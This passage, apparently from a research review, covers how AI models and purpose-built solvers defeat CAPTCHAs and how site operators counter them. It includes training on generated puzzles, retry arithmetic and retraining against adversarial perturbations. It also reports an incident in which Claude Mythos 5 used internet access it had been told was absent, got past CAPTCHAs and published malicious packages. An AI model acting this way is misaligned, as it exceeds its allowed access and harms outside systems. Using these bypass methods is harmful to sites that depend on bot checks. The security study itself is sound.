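The project's website lists seven misread instructions, but the percentage and the total both imply 37. Either way, Halligan nearly always identified what an unfamiliar puzzle required, and most of its failures came from poor perception or imprecision.

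### What writing things down adds

Many researchers credit progress on these puzzles to written reasoning. Song, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning under Vision*, tested this on CAPTCHA-X, their collection of 1,839 puzzles in seven categories from live websites. They had ten models attempt the puzzles twice, once giving click positions directly and once writing out reasoning steps first.

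Without written steps, the models' pass rates averaged 15.7%. Song and colleagues report that the steps improved this by 38.75% in relative terms, but the individual pass rates in their paper, averaged over all models and categories, rise only to 20.1%, a relative gain of about 28%. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported a relative gain of 27.5% from a starting average of 21.9%. The starting average fell mainly because the later version added three open models, two of which solved nothing.

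The choice of model mattered much more than the written steps. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 60% without them, and no other model exceeded 32% with them. Long reasoning can also cause failures when a puzzle has a time limit. In *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, a test by the vendor Roundtable, OpenAI's GPT-5 spent so long reasoning and repeatedly clicking and unclicking the same squares that many challenges timed out.

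Song and colleagues built a solver that raised the average success rate of OpenAI's o3 from about 12% with written steps alone to 78%. They had seen models contradict themselves, mistake a five-by-five board for a three-by-three one, and reason correctly but click in the wrong place. Their solver converts a board into a grid of symbols before reasoning about it, and for other puzzles it locates the objects in a separate step. It also rejects incoherent reasoning before clicking.

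The paper's main figure of 83.9% combines the better result in each category from two versions of this solver, one using o3 and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini version alone averages 83.6%, so combining them makes little difference. Reasoning seems to help most when the solver has first recorded the scene correctly and can then click accurately. The results fit this narrower claim better than Song and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning is the decisive ability.

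*CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on that record. Before choosing an action, its solver must draw the scene as a diagram in plain text characters, which fixes the number of objects and their layout. The solver must also list attributes such as colour in a legend and state which objects touch, overlap or connect. For the mug puzzle, the diagram would have to show five objects, so a forgotten mug, which could easily go unnoticed in a paragraph of free description, would show up as a wrong total.

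The solver then checks its intended click by examining an enlarged view of the area around it and by solving altered versions of the puzzle, such as a mirror image with "left" and "right" swapped in the instruction. It chooses the most common answer across the versions.

Sun and colleagues tested CaptchaAgent on Open CaptchaWorld, a public collection of 225 puzzles in 20 types. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaptchaAgent passed 46.8% and an ordinary browser agent passed 25.0%. Removing the record lowered CaptchaAgent's pass rate the most, to 29.2%. The rate was 34.8% without the vote and 36.8% without the enlarged view. These figures come from single runs, so the two-point difference between the last two is weak evidence that the vote matters more.

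The solver's design partly explains the remaining failures. A diagram made of text characters can show that one icon connects to another, but not an exact angle or slider position. The solver also missed small or partly hidden objects, and sometimes the page changed before its click registered. The vote does not help when every version of the puzzle omits the same object.

### Training on CAPTCHAs again

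These solvers leave the vision-language model unchanged. In *CaptchaMind*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a fairly small model, with seven billion parameters, on 16,000 puzzles of eight types. They generated the puzzles with a program, so they knew where every relevant object was without labelling the puzzles by hand.

The model learned from half of the puzzles by imitating correct solutions. The other half was used for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts puzzles and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. CaptchaMind earned rewards for solving a puzzle and for correct clicks along the way. On the two puzzle types where imitation had worked worst, it also earned a reward for first drawing boxes around the relevant parts of the picture. Rewarding only the final answer can reinforce a lucky guess, whereas the boxes let Wang and colleagues reward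 the model for finding those parts.

CaptchaMind passed 82.9% of 1,600 test puzzles. It passed 68.1% when trained by imitation alone, and 78.9% with the full training minus the reward for boxes. Only two puzzle types used that reward. Adding it raised the pass rate from 56% to 71% on a puzzle about connected icons and from 54.5% to 71% on picture selection. With reinforcement learning but no imitation stage, the model passed 25.6%, because a model that almost never succeeds receives too few rewards to learn from.

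Wang and colleagues also found that CaptchaMind succeeded 16% of the time when it boxed less than a fifth of the relevant regions, and about 90% of the time when it boxed more than three-fifths. They take this as proof that finding the right regions determines success. The same correlation would also appear if some puzzles were simply harder, but the experiment without the reward for boxes supports their view for the two puzzle types concerned.

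Fifty volunteers who tried to tell the generated puzzles from screenshots of live CAPTCHAs were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Yet CaptchaMind's pass rate fell to 71.0% on 100 real screenshots, which included variants and visual styles missing from its training.

*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) expanded the training material to 50,000 puzzles of 20 types. A program replayed each solution in a real browser to confirm that the page accepted it. Zhang and colleagues then trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 12,000 of the puzzles with written reasoning, and afterwards applied reinforcement learning with rewards from the page's own checker. They call this model CaptchaAgent, but it is unrelated to Sun and colleagues' solver of the same name.

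The model passed 11.4% of 4,000 test puzzles before training, 70.5% after the first stage of training and 71.7% after the second. People passed 94.1%. Much of the first-stage gain probably came from learning to finish the task. The untrained model submitted an answer in only 20.5% of attempts, and nearly all of those submissions were on the four puzzle types that submit automatically. The trained model submitted an answer in 96.8% of attempts.

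The remaining gap is concentrated in a few types:

| Puzzle | Trained model | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add up the dice in several pictures | 7.3% | 83.0% |
| Select every grid cell that an object occupies | 10.4% | 73.5% |
| Click the far end of a path | 20.1% | 100% |
| Drag a piece into its gap | 43.9% | 99.5% |

In all four, one small error fails the whole puzzle. Dice and sliders do not always resist training, since CaptchaMind passed 72.5% of its dice puzzles and 91.5% of its sliders. Zhang and colleagues' dice puzzles can spread the dice over up to six pictures, and their model often ran out of turns before submitting a total.

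### Whether changing the puzzle still works

Teoh and colleagues argue that a general solver undermines the operators' old defence of changing the puzzle, and their best evidence comes from live use. For 30 days, Halligan attempted tasks from a commercial solving service that normally relies on people, and it passed 70.6% of the visual challenges. The tasks included 26 types of puzzle, 17 of which were not in the researchers' benchmark. Unfamiliarity clearly did not stop the solver, but its higher success rate than on the benchmark does not show that the new puzzles were easier, because the mix of puzzles was different.

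Other solvers give a more mixed picture:

| Solver | Main test | Familiar types from another source | New types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oedipus | 63.5% | – | 51.3% (two types) |
| Halligan | 60.7% | – | 70.6% (live tasks, 17 of 26 types new) |
| Song and colleagues' solver | 83.9% | – | 92% (three types) |
| CaptchaMind | 82.9% | 66.2% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues' model | 71.7% | 51.0% | 20.0% |

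Some of the figures for new types are weak evidence. One of Oedipus's two new types had already appeared in the study that guided its design. Song and colleagues compare their results on three new types with a previous best of 40%, but that figure was an average over all 20 types in Open CaptchaWorld, which may have been harder than the three.

The 20.0% is more informative because it comes from Halligan's 2,600 challenges, none of whose types appeared in Zhang and colleagues' training. Halligan, with no CAPTCHA training, passed three times as many. The two systems used different interfaces, so training may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model trained on CAPTCHAs seems to depend partly on familiar puzzles, as the old detectors did, so an operator could still lower its success rate by switching to a new type. The drop may be temporary, because an attacker can write a program to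 generate training puzzles of the new type, as both training teams did, and use a general solver in the meantime.

The errors that general solvers still make give a site some protection if it limits attempts, but much less if it keeps serving new puzzles. Halligan fails about four challenges in ten, but if its errors were independent, it would pass at least one of three challenges 94% of the time. Real errors do repeat, which makes retrying less effective. Zhang and colleagues' model passed the path puzzle 20.1% of the time on a single attempt and 49.2% within five, whereas independent errors would have given 67%.

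Averages over many CAPTCHA types also understate how much a site can gain by switching types, since it can choose the one solvers fail most often. Song and colleagues list Halligan's pass rate as 98% on a puzzle about swapping icons and 23% on one about spatial relations. Sun and colleagues expect little lasting benefit from adding more objects or relations, because a solver can list them, but they found that exact angles, positions and ordered clicks remained hard.

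Varying the wording of a CAPTCHA's instructions may also make it harder for automated solvers. *VIPER Strike* (2026) describes a visual-reasoning puzzle solver that stayed above 90% accuracy with several language models. It succeeded less often when the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing the task.

Newer models may not share these weaknesses, though. Oedipus averaged 63.5% with GPT-4, but Sun and colleagues list it at 73.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a later model from Anthropic. Its rotation score rose only from about 38% to 43%, so some weaknesses last longer than others. An operator who switches puzzles now has to find a task that people pass but current models fail, and retest it whenever a better model comes out.

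## Which puzzles current models pass and fail

The solvers in the previous section are purpose-built. Website operators also need to know which puzzles an ordinary model fails on its own. Since 2025, several groups have published benchmarks (fixed collections of puzzles with known answers) that measure this.

The benchmarks broadly agree that models now recognise things about as well as people do, but often fail when they have to hit an exact spot, count, remember which object is where, or click in a set order. But scores have changed so fast that a result from 2025 is a poor guide to current models.

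### What the benchmarks measure

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 225 puzzles that Sun and colleagues later used to test their solver. The puzzles cover 20 types and leave out distorted text and simple picture classification, which older programs already solve. Commercial providers don't publish their puzzles, so Luo and colleagues used pictures drawn by designers or generated by GPT-4o. They tested each model as an agent that could click, drag and type in a browser. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent in May 2025, built on OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%, and agents built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 25.0%.

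These scores are coarse because each agent was tested on each puzzle type only once. o3's 40% is eight puzzles out of 20, three more than each of the next two agents. The scores also don't match the paper's breakdown by type, which lists o3 as solving seven types and the older o1 as solving five, although o1's overall score of 5% is one puzzle. These problems are too small to explain the gap between agents and people, but they make the ranking of the agents unreliable.

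In *COGNITION*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 18 of the 20 types without the browser, counting GPT-5.1 with and without extended reasoning as two models. They sent each model the picture and the instruction, and it replied with a number, a choice or a pair of coordinates. The average pass rate was 42.3%, and GPT-5 did best at 59.4%. Clearer instructions written for each type raised the average to only 43.4%, so unclear wording was not the main obstacle.

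In *MCA-Bench*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured how well a small model solves each kind of puzzle after training on it. They built 20 tasks with more than 180,000 training examples and 4,000 test puzzles, and trained a separate add-on for each task on top of one seven-billion-parameter model. Averaged over the tasks, the trained model passed 64% of the puzzles and people passed 86%. The model beat people on seven tasks and failed almost completely on two.

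| Task in MCA-Bench | Trained model | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick out a colour | 99.0% | 88.5% |
| Read a distorted word | 98.5% | 84.0% |
| Select pictures in a 3×3 grid | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Slide a block into place | 36.0% | 74.0% |
| Select cells of one full image | 35.0% | 74.0% |
| Turn a picture upright | 28.0% | 76.0% |
| Arithmetic by pointing and clicking | 2.5% | 78.0% |
| Swap pieces of a 3×3 jigsaw | 1.5% | 80.5% |

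The model received every picture at 224 by 224 pixels, which probably hurt its performance on tasks with small targets. Some of its failures may therefore be due more to this resolution than to the limits of vision-language models in general.

*CAPTURE* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has the largest of these test sets, with 61,464 real commercial puzzles from 31 vendors, sorted into 25 types. A model drafted the answers, and 25 people corrected them. Current models did poorly, but separating the instruction from the picture and having the model reread and describe the puzzle improved their results by up to 69%.

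CAPTURE does not measure pass rates on the live puzzles because it turns each one into a written question. For example, one commercial puzzle shows dice next to a number, and in CAPTURE's version the model only has to say whether the dice add up to that number, yes or no. The model never has to click anything, and it will be right half the time if it guesses.

### Puzzles people actually meet

A benchmark that weights every puzzle type equally can also misrepresent the mix of puzzles people encounter on the web. According to *CAPTURE*, about 90% of websites that use a CAPTCHA use Google's reCAPTCHA, and another 7% use hCaptcha. A rare puzzle from a small vendor can count as much toward the benchmark's average as the familiar street scenes.

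In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this. They found 2,095 websites with CAPTCHAs in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and grouped the puzzles into 18 categories. They then simulated visitors following random links among these sites and weighted each category by how often the visitors encountered it.

Weighting each puzzle type by how often visitors meet it can change a model's score a great deal. Suppose a model passes 90% of one type and 10% of another. Its plain average is 50%, but if 90% of the puzzles visitors meet are the first type, its weighted pass rate is 82%. A benchmark that reports only the plain average could therefore understate how often the model would pass CAPTCHAs on the web.

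On this measure, an eight-billion-parameter model that the MirrorCAPTCHA team trained on generated puzzles scored 9.4% higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the runner-up. The measure's weights suit an assistant that browses widely for a user better than they suit an attacker, since someone who wants a thousand email accounts will face only the puzzles on a few sign-up pages.

### How fast the scores moved

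Open CaptchaWorld and COGNITION share most of their puzzle types, so they give a rough picture of what changed in about six months.

| Puzzle | Agents that passed, of nine (Open CaptchaWorld, May 2025) | Average pass rate of seven models (COGNITION, late 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Click the named animal | 9 | over 60% |
| Recognise what pictures show | 6 | over 60% |
| Swap two cells to complete a line ("Bingo") | 2 | over 60% |
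| Follow a path | 2 | over 60% |
| Select the cells an object occupies | 3 | under 20% |
| Turn an object to match another | 1 | under 20% |
| Put a dot at the end of a path | 0 | under 20% |
| Click icons in a given order | 0 | under 20% |
| Add up dice | 0 | under 20% |

Three more puzzle types, which no agent had passed in May, averaged over 40% in COGNITION. The scores rose partly because the models were newer and partly because they only had to state an answer, while the earlier agents also had to carry it out on a page.

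By February 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped build Open CaptchaWorld, were reporting much higher scores in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*. At their default reasoning settings, leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 passed every "Select Animal" puzzle and 80% to 90% of the Bingo puzzles.

Agents have improved a lot on Bingo but little on Select Animal, which all nine agents had already passed in 2025. On Bingo, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 copied the grid into text row by row, went through the possible swaps until one completed a line, and then clicked two cells and submitted. Liu and colleagues conclude that a puzzle is no longer safe if a program can turn it into a short search and check every step.

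The 40% figure that 2026 papers still quote from Open CaptchaWorld describes agents built on models from the spring of 2025. Replacing it with 90% would also be misleading, because that figure comes from one of the easier puzzle types. None of these benchmarks includes GPT-6 or Claude Mythos 5, the strong 2026 models that appear later in this section.

### Exact positions

Many of the puzzles that models still struggle with require a precise point. In one Open CaptchaWorld puzzle, the visitor has to put a dot at the end of a path. The o3 agent worked out that the dot belonged there, but repeatedly clicked near the centre of the picture. COGNITION, by Wang and colleagues, found the same fault in GPT-5's reasoning, which described the right region but gave coordinates outside the area that counted as correct.

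Small errors in click position often don't matter on a grid. If a picture 300 pixels wide has three columns, a click aimed at the middle of a tile can land almost 50 pixels to one side and still count. The same error would fail a puzzle that requires placing a dot within 10 pixels of its target. Sliders require similar precision, and o3 failed the slider puzzle even though it interpreted the task correctly.

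### Counting

A model has to read every die correctly to get the total, unless two mistakes cancel out, so the chance of failure rises with the number of dice, as it does with the number of pictures in a grid. In COGNITION, GPT-5 failed every dice puzzle even when given two solved examples, and took about 92 seconds on each. Wang and colleagues found totals that were off by one and final answers that contradicted the model's working.

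The trained model in MCA-Bench had little trouble with addition itself, solving 98.5% of sums written as text. It solved 69.5% of sums shown as distorted characters, but only 2.5% of tasks that combined arithmetic with pointing and clicking. Some counting puzzles are easier, and the models tested in COGNITION averaged over 40% on one about darts.

### Keeping objects in their places

To solve a scrambled jigsaw, the solver has to recognise what is on each piece and keep track of where the piece is and where it belongs. In MCA-Bench, the trained model passed 1.5% of the jigsaws, while people passed 80.5%. The model's results on grids suggest the same weakness. It passed 96% of ordinary 3×3 selections, but 35% when it had to select cells of one full image.

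Detectors avoided this problem because they gave coordinates for every object. A general model working alone has to work out for itself that the bus is in the second row, third column. Wang and colleagues found cases in GPT-5's written reasoning where the model identified icons and groups of dice correctly but then combined them wrongly.

### Clicking in order

Another puzzle shows a strip of icons, such as a duck, an umbrella, a key and a tree, which the visitor must click in the same order in a larger picture. This combines the previous difficulties, because the solver must recognise each icon, locate it, and keep track of its place in the strip. GPT-5 passed 10% of these puzzles in COGNITION, and 25% after seeing two solved examples.

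Luo and colleagues asked people and models to count the steps needed to solve such a puzzle. One person counted three: look at the order, find the icons and click them. The o3 model counted five, including memorising the order and checking the page after every click. Luo and colleagues call this overthinking. Liu and colleagues later found that agents tended to reason more on the existing puzzle types they failed most, but this doesn't prove that reasoning caused the failures, because a model may reason longer when a puzzle is hard.

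Sometimes a model starts with the wrong strategy. In an object-matching puzzle, o3 relied on the image filenames and text in the page's code instead of looking at the images.

### What a designer can do with the pattern

Wang and colleagues recommend puzzles that require identifying a precise position, counting a few objects, or combining several such abilities. They describe these tasks as natural for people if the picture is not too crowded.

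In MCA-Bench, people passed 89% of puzzles on the seven tasks where the trained model beat them, but only 80% on the model's five worst tasks. A puzzle that combined several of those five tasks would presumably block more people as well as more bots. Newer designs built around models' weaknesses face the same problem.

The benchmark scores are also based on few puzzles. Wang and colleagues started from just over 300 puzzles in 20 types, roughly 15 per type, so one puzzle can move a type's score by six or seven percentage points. They classed rotation as nearly broken because GPT-5's score rose from 0% to 50% after two examples, but that increase may represent only a few puzzles.

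### A script that beat the models

Rotation puzzles also show why failure by a general model is weak evidence that a puzzle is secure. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* describes a study by two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences. One of their puzzles shows a photograph with a disc cut out and rotated, and the visitor must turn the disc back to match the rest of the picture.

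The researchers wrote a script that finds the circle with a method from the 1970s and then compares the disc with its surroundings. It solved all ten test puzzles in 0.006 seconds each. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven and took 67 seconds per puzzle, over 10,000 times as long. GPT-4o and Grok solved one each, about what guessing would achieve with eight possible answers. According to the article's headline, an AI solver also dropped a right answer after further reasoning.

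Ten puzzles are too few to estimate Gemini's pass rate precisely, since a score of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The script's result is stronger evidence, and an attacker who faces only rotation puzzles has no reason to use a general model. A website that switched to rotation because GPT-5 failed it in COGNITION would have picked a puzzle that can be solved with fifty-year-old mathematics. Dedicated programs might also solve the dice and click-order puzzles, though these benchmarks did not test any.

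### Two reports from September 2026

In early September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 reportedly completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game by Neal Agarwal that parodies CAPTCHAs. Days later, news outlets reported that a powerful Claude model could not pick the odd shape out of a set. The security expert Bruce Schneier cited both reports in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026) and concluded that it was hard to know what to believe.

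The game includes much of what models failed in 2025. *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, lists levels that require the player to find Waldo in a crowd, repeat a sequence on a soundboard, draw a perfect circle and park a car. Schneier notes that none of the reports he had read was official. Neither he nor 爱范儿 says how many attempts or how much time GPT-6 needed.

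People also find the game hard. One of Schneier's readers got stuck on level 4, unable to work out which pictures counted as vegetables. Finishing the game therefore takes persistence and a willingness to guess at unstated rules, and there is no account or ticket to protect from a persistent player.

Anthropic (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise in which it told its model Claude Mythos 5 that there was no internet access, although a configuration error had left the connection open. The model tried to register an account with PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and met a CAPTCHA. According to a news account that Schneier quotes, it went over the same shapes repeatedly, doubting each choice, until the challenge expired. It also had trouble recognising that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window.

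Mythos 5 failed some CAPTCHA attempts but eventually passed, although *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that the test had stumped it. The TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026) covers more of the transcript. The model got past the CAPTCHA, faced it again when it tried to log back in, and also passed a slider puzzle on another site. After about 150 more pages of reasoning, it worked out that it had been too slow and that its security token was expiring, and it then finished in time. Anthropic confirms that the model registered an account and published three versions of a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed.

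The two reports conflict much less than the headlines suggest. Both models eventually got through. The reports also covered different models at different times. Anthropic first disclosed the Mythos 5 incident on 30 July, over a month before the reports about GPT-6. The evidence about Claude is stronger because Anthropic has published the transcript, which shows that the model could pass visual tests, but slowly and unreliably.

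How well a CAPTCHA protects a website depends on the attacker. The transcript runs to 1,022 pages, and a large part of it concerns CAPTCHAs. That much effort per account would be impractical for a spammer who wants thousands of accounts, but not for an agent that needs only one. In this case, the CAPTCHA only delayed the agent.

GPT-6 seems to be better at locating items exactly in an image, a skill that earlier models lacked. The evidence is one benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, in which a model has to find a described item, such as a button, in a screenshot. The Chinese outlet reports that GPT-6 scored 92.7% without tools and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%, so errors fell by about two-thirds. Finding buttons is a different task from solving CAPTCHAs, but a model that does it this reliably may well have less trouble placing a dot or clicking icons. Tests from 2025 that classed exact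 location as hard need to be repeated on models of this generation.

### Clocks, retries and risk scores

Most benchmarks would miss Mythos 5's trouble with expired challenges. COGNITION recorded how long each answer took but did not count slow answers as failures, and GPT-5 ranked first. In Roundtable's test on live reCAPTCHA v2 puzzles, timeouts left GPT-5 far behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which passed 60%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed 56%. A time limit can reverse a ranking, though it also penalises people who read or move slowly.

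Retries improve a solver's chance of passing. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, a model that passes 40% of single attempts would pass within three attempts 78% of the time, assuming each attempt is independent. A model that never solves dice puzzles gains nothing from more of them, but it gains a lot if the site offers another type of puzzle after a failure.

Live systems also check the visitor's browser and mouse movements. The agents in Open CaptchaWorld worked on a test page run by the researchers, where no provider made these checks, and the models in COGNITION had no browser at all. On a real site, a solver may get more puzzles after a correct answer, or get through without any, depending on its risk score. Benchmark scores can therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a bot gets in.

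Anyone can download the Open CaptchaWorld puzzles and their answers, so newer models may have been trained on them. CAPTURE collected new puzzles partly to avoid this, but then published them too. To check whether a puzzle still works, a website operator would have to test current models on new examples, under the site's own time limit and retry rules.

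## Altering pictures so that machines misread them

If a website can't find a task that models fail, it can keep a familiar task and alter the picture. Text CAPTCHAs did this crudely, with warping and clutter that also made them harder for people to read. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make a model misread a picture while people see no difference. In most research on these perturbations, the person altering the picture is the attacker, but with CAPTCHAs the website alters it to defend against the solver's model.

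The idea appealed to CAPTCHA designers because ordinary distortion had begun to hinder people more than programs. Xu, Yan and Yu (2023), in *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation*, call perturbation an ideal solution to this problem, but they also review ways solvers can counter it.

### How a small change misleads a model

Suppose a model f should give the answer y for a picture x. The website looks for a change δ that makes the model's error, L(f(x + δ), y), as large as possible without changing any pixel by more than a small amount ε (|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i). If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 4, a grey pixel at 128 can take any value from 124 to 132, a change few people would notice.

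Such small changes can matter because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a simple model multiplies each pixel by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score for "bus". To lower the score, the website darkens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each change lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, so with 10,000 pixels whose weights are all of size w, the score falls by 10,000εw. Random noise of the same strength would be at least as visible, but it would typically shift the score by only about 100εw because most of its changes would cancel out.

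Real networks are more complicated, so a program builds the perturbation in several small steps and recalculates the best direction after each one. It needs a copy of the target model, or at least a stand-in that behaves like it.

The same arithmetic explains why a perturbation often fails on a differently built model. If a second model has weights vᵢ whose signs are unrelated to those of wᵢ, the changes raise its score at some pixels and lower it at others, so the perturbation has little more effect than faint noise. An attack therefore carries over better when the two models' errors respond to the same pixels in the same direction.

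Early designs mostly targeted solvers that used trained recognition models. *Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (2019) describes a system for generating perturbed text and picture puzzles, and reports much better security against nine attacks with similar usability. *Capture the Bot* (2020) proposes conspicuous patches and pictures that look meaningless to people, because these fool models of different designs more reliably than faint perturbations do. People can see these alterations, but the paper maintains that they can still recognise the pictures they need.

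Retraining was the more serious problem, because an attacker can collect altered puzzles, pay people to label them and train a new solver on them. *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples* (2021) points out that earlier designs had ignored this, and that solvers still read more than 30% of one design's puzzles. The paper reports a recognition rate below one in a million for its own design. In 2021, though, an attacker still needed people to label the puzzles.

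### A detector that recovered

In September 2026 Salman and Bicakci tested using a vision-language model for the labelling instead. Their solver combines such a model with the detector that Plesner and colleagues published in 2024. They also took the role of the website and altered pictures to fool the detector, changing no pixel value by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The perturbations reduced the detector's accuracy on single pictures from 83.1% to 0%, but reduced the vision-language model's accuracy on the same pictures only from 78.7% to 75.0%, because they were not designed to fool that model and transferred poorly to it.

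This left the solver with a working source of labels. After the detector was retrained on about 1,800 altered pictures labelled by the vision-language model, roughly what 200 puzzles would supply, it got 57% of altered pictures right. With about 11,000 pictures it reached 65%, compared with 71% when the labels were perfect. Retraining also lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 83% to 73%.

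These figures apply to perturbations aimed at the original detector, but a real website could aim new ones at the retrained version. Salman and Bicakci therefore simulated a year-long contest with twelve monthly rounds. In each round, the defender retrained its own copy of the detector and built new perturbations against it. The solver then retrained on the results. In some months the solver's accuracy fell almost to zero before retraining. After retraining, it averaged 60% to 64%, depending on the version of the solver.

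The versions differed much more before retraining. A solver that the defender could copy almost exactly averaged 28.4% on new perturbations, while one trained on the vision-language model's labels averaged 58.2%. That model mislabelled about 30% of the altered training pictures, and the defender could not reproduce its mistakes, so the solver's detector came to differ from the defender's. Salman and Bicakci measured how similarly the two detectors' errors responded to the same pixel changes, on a scale where 1 means identically and 0 means no relation. Compared with the defender's detector, the near-copy scored 0.42 and the version trained on mislabelled pictures scored 0.02. Even detectors of the same design can differ enough that perturbations made against one no longer fool the other.

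The defender in these experiments knew which detector the solver had started from and how the solver retrained it, but did not know that the solver used a vision-language model, and never targeted one. Anybody can download that model, so a real website could try to build perturbations that fool both it and the detector. The solver could respond by switching to another model. The study does not measure how well either tactic would work, so it does not show that vision-language models are immune to perturbation.

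The year was also simulated. No website served the altered pictures, and the monthly schedule was assumed. A site that changed its target every day might keep the detector's accuracy low for longer, because a solver needs time to collect and learn from a few hundred puzzles. Daily changes would not help much against an attacker who could afford to use the vision-language model on every picture, since that model's accuracy stayed at about 75% throughout.

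All these scores are for single pictures. If errors were independent, 62% accuracy per picture would mean passing only about 1.4% of nine-picture grids, but this estimate is probably far too low. The full solver scored 85.4% on single unaltered pictures, which by the same formula would mean passing 24% of puzzles. But on Google's live demonstration page it solved 181 of 206 puzzles (87.9%) at the first attempt and passed all 100 sessions. As with Plesner's classifier, the single-picture test was harder than a live puzzle because the solver had to name each object. Nobody has measured how often it passes whole puzzles made of perturbed pictures.

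The solver could also use the vision-language model's labels to learn new kinds of object. With five training pictures, about as many as one puzzle supplies, the detector learned to recognise 86% of taxis and 74% of tractors, but only 48% of boats, which vary more in appearance. Its recognition of objects it had learned earlier fell by about 7 percentage points after it learned taxis or tractors, and by about 17 after boats. Changing the objects in a website's puzzles may therefore, in some cases, protect it for only a puzzle or two, instead of the weeks it took to label pictures by hand.

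### Pictures hidden inside other pictures

Other designers alter the picture openly and rely on people to see past the alteration. Ding, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *IllusionCAPTCHA*, were sceptical of perturbation because it carries over poorly from one model to another, and a new model with better vision can defeat it. Their test uses an image generator to blend a word or a familiar object into an unrelated scene. From close up, the result might look like a forest, but the patches of light and shade also form the word "sun". The visitor chooses among four descriptions. One gives the hidden content, and the other three describe the forest, two of them at length to attract models that tend to choose detailed answers.

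In a first survey, ten people identified 83% of the hidden words and 88% of the hidden objects. In a second, 20 of 23 people (87%) passed the full test on the first attempt and two more on the second. People usually failed because they did not know the name of a television character they recognised. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed none of 30 puzzles and chose the decoy answer every time.

A program that picked one of the four descriptions at random would pass a quarter of the time, so the models' 0% on the multiple-choice test partly measures how well the bait works. Both models also scored 0% when Ding and colleagues asked them to name the hidden content, which is better evidence that they could not see it, though the marking was strict. A model had to name the particular bridge, for example, and GPT-4o once made out the shape of a character but could not say who it was. Both samples are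 small. With 20 passes out of 23, the true human pass rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 97%, and 30 failures in a row are compatible with a machine pass rate of up to about 10%.

Newer models have not done better at reading similar pictures directly. In *Position*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, 150 pictures with hidden text and 150 with characters distorted in three dimensions. Every model scored 0% on both sets at the first attempt. With 32 attempts per picture, one model found the text in one picture.

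Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to how these models work: the vision part turns the picture into a summary suited to language, and the language part then reasons about that summary. If the summary leaves out the faint overall pattern, more reasoning can't recover it. To test this, they retrained different parts of one model. Retraining only the language part left the score on hidden text at 0%, while retraining only the vision part raised it to 86.7% and raised the score on distorted characters to 94.0%. The gains did not carry over to pictures in other styles. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had memorised patterns and that only a new architecture would fix the problem.

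An attacker doesn't need a new architecture, though. The retrained model could read one style, which is enough against a website that uses that style. A simpler remedy is to shrink the picture, which works much as squinting or stepping back often does for people. *SemVink* (2025) reports that models which missed the hidden content at full size identified 91% to 100% of it when the picture was much smaller. They failed at full size evidently because of the scale, not because they couldn't recognise the pattern.

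Shrinking the picture doesn't always work so well. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ControlTrace*, built 6,000 such pictures with the hidden content at three strengths. Given the unprocessed pictures, a fairly small vision-language model identified 6.3% of the hidden outlines and 2.6% of the hidden words. Shrinking the pictures raised these figures to 19% and 54%, and combining views at several scales, a method from *SMSP* (2026), raised them to 33% and 63%. Liu and colleagues then trained a small network to recover the hidden pattern first, and the model identified 60% of outlines and 62% of words.

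The trained network gained most where the pattern was faintest, but even there it led to the right answer for only 45% of outlines and 28% of words. A website could make its pictures safer by hiding the content more faintly, but people would presumably miss it more often too, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how often. The website could also switch to another image generator. The network's success rate on outlines fell below 5% on pictures made with one other combination of tools. An attacker would then have to train on the new pictures, much as the old detectors had to learn new objects.

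Yuekang Li, one of the designers of IllusionCAPTCHA, expects models to get better at solving it. According to PetaPixel's *This AI-Generated Optical Illusion Test Could Replace CAPTCHAs* (2025), Li thinks CAPTCHAs may eventually have to test for things that AI can do and people can't. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

### Blur, noise and snow

Some researchers have returned to ordinary distortion because they think general models may handle it worse than the recognisers that broke text CAPTCHAs. *Improving CAPTCHA Robustness via Controlled Image Corruptions* (Uppur, Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) applied seven kinds of corruption to text CAPTCHAs at five levels of severity. It tested 23 people and two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and pooled the models' scores. On clean text, the models scored 90% and people 100%.

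| Type of damage | Models, medium severity | People, medium severity | Models, highest severity | People, highest severity |
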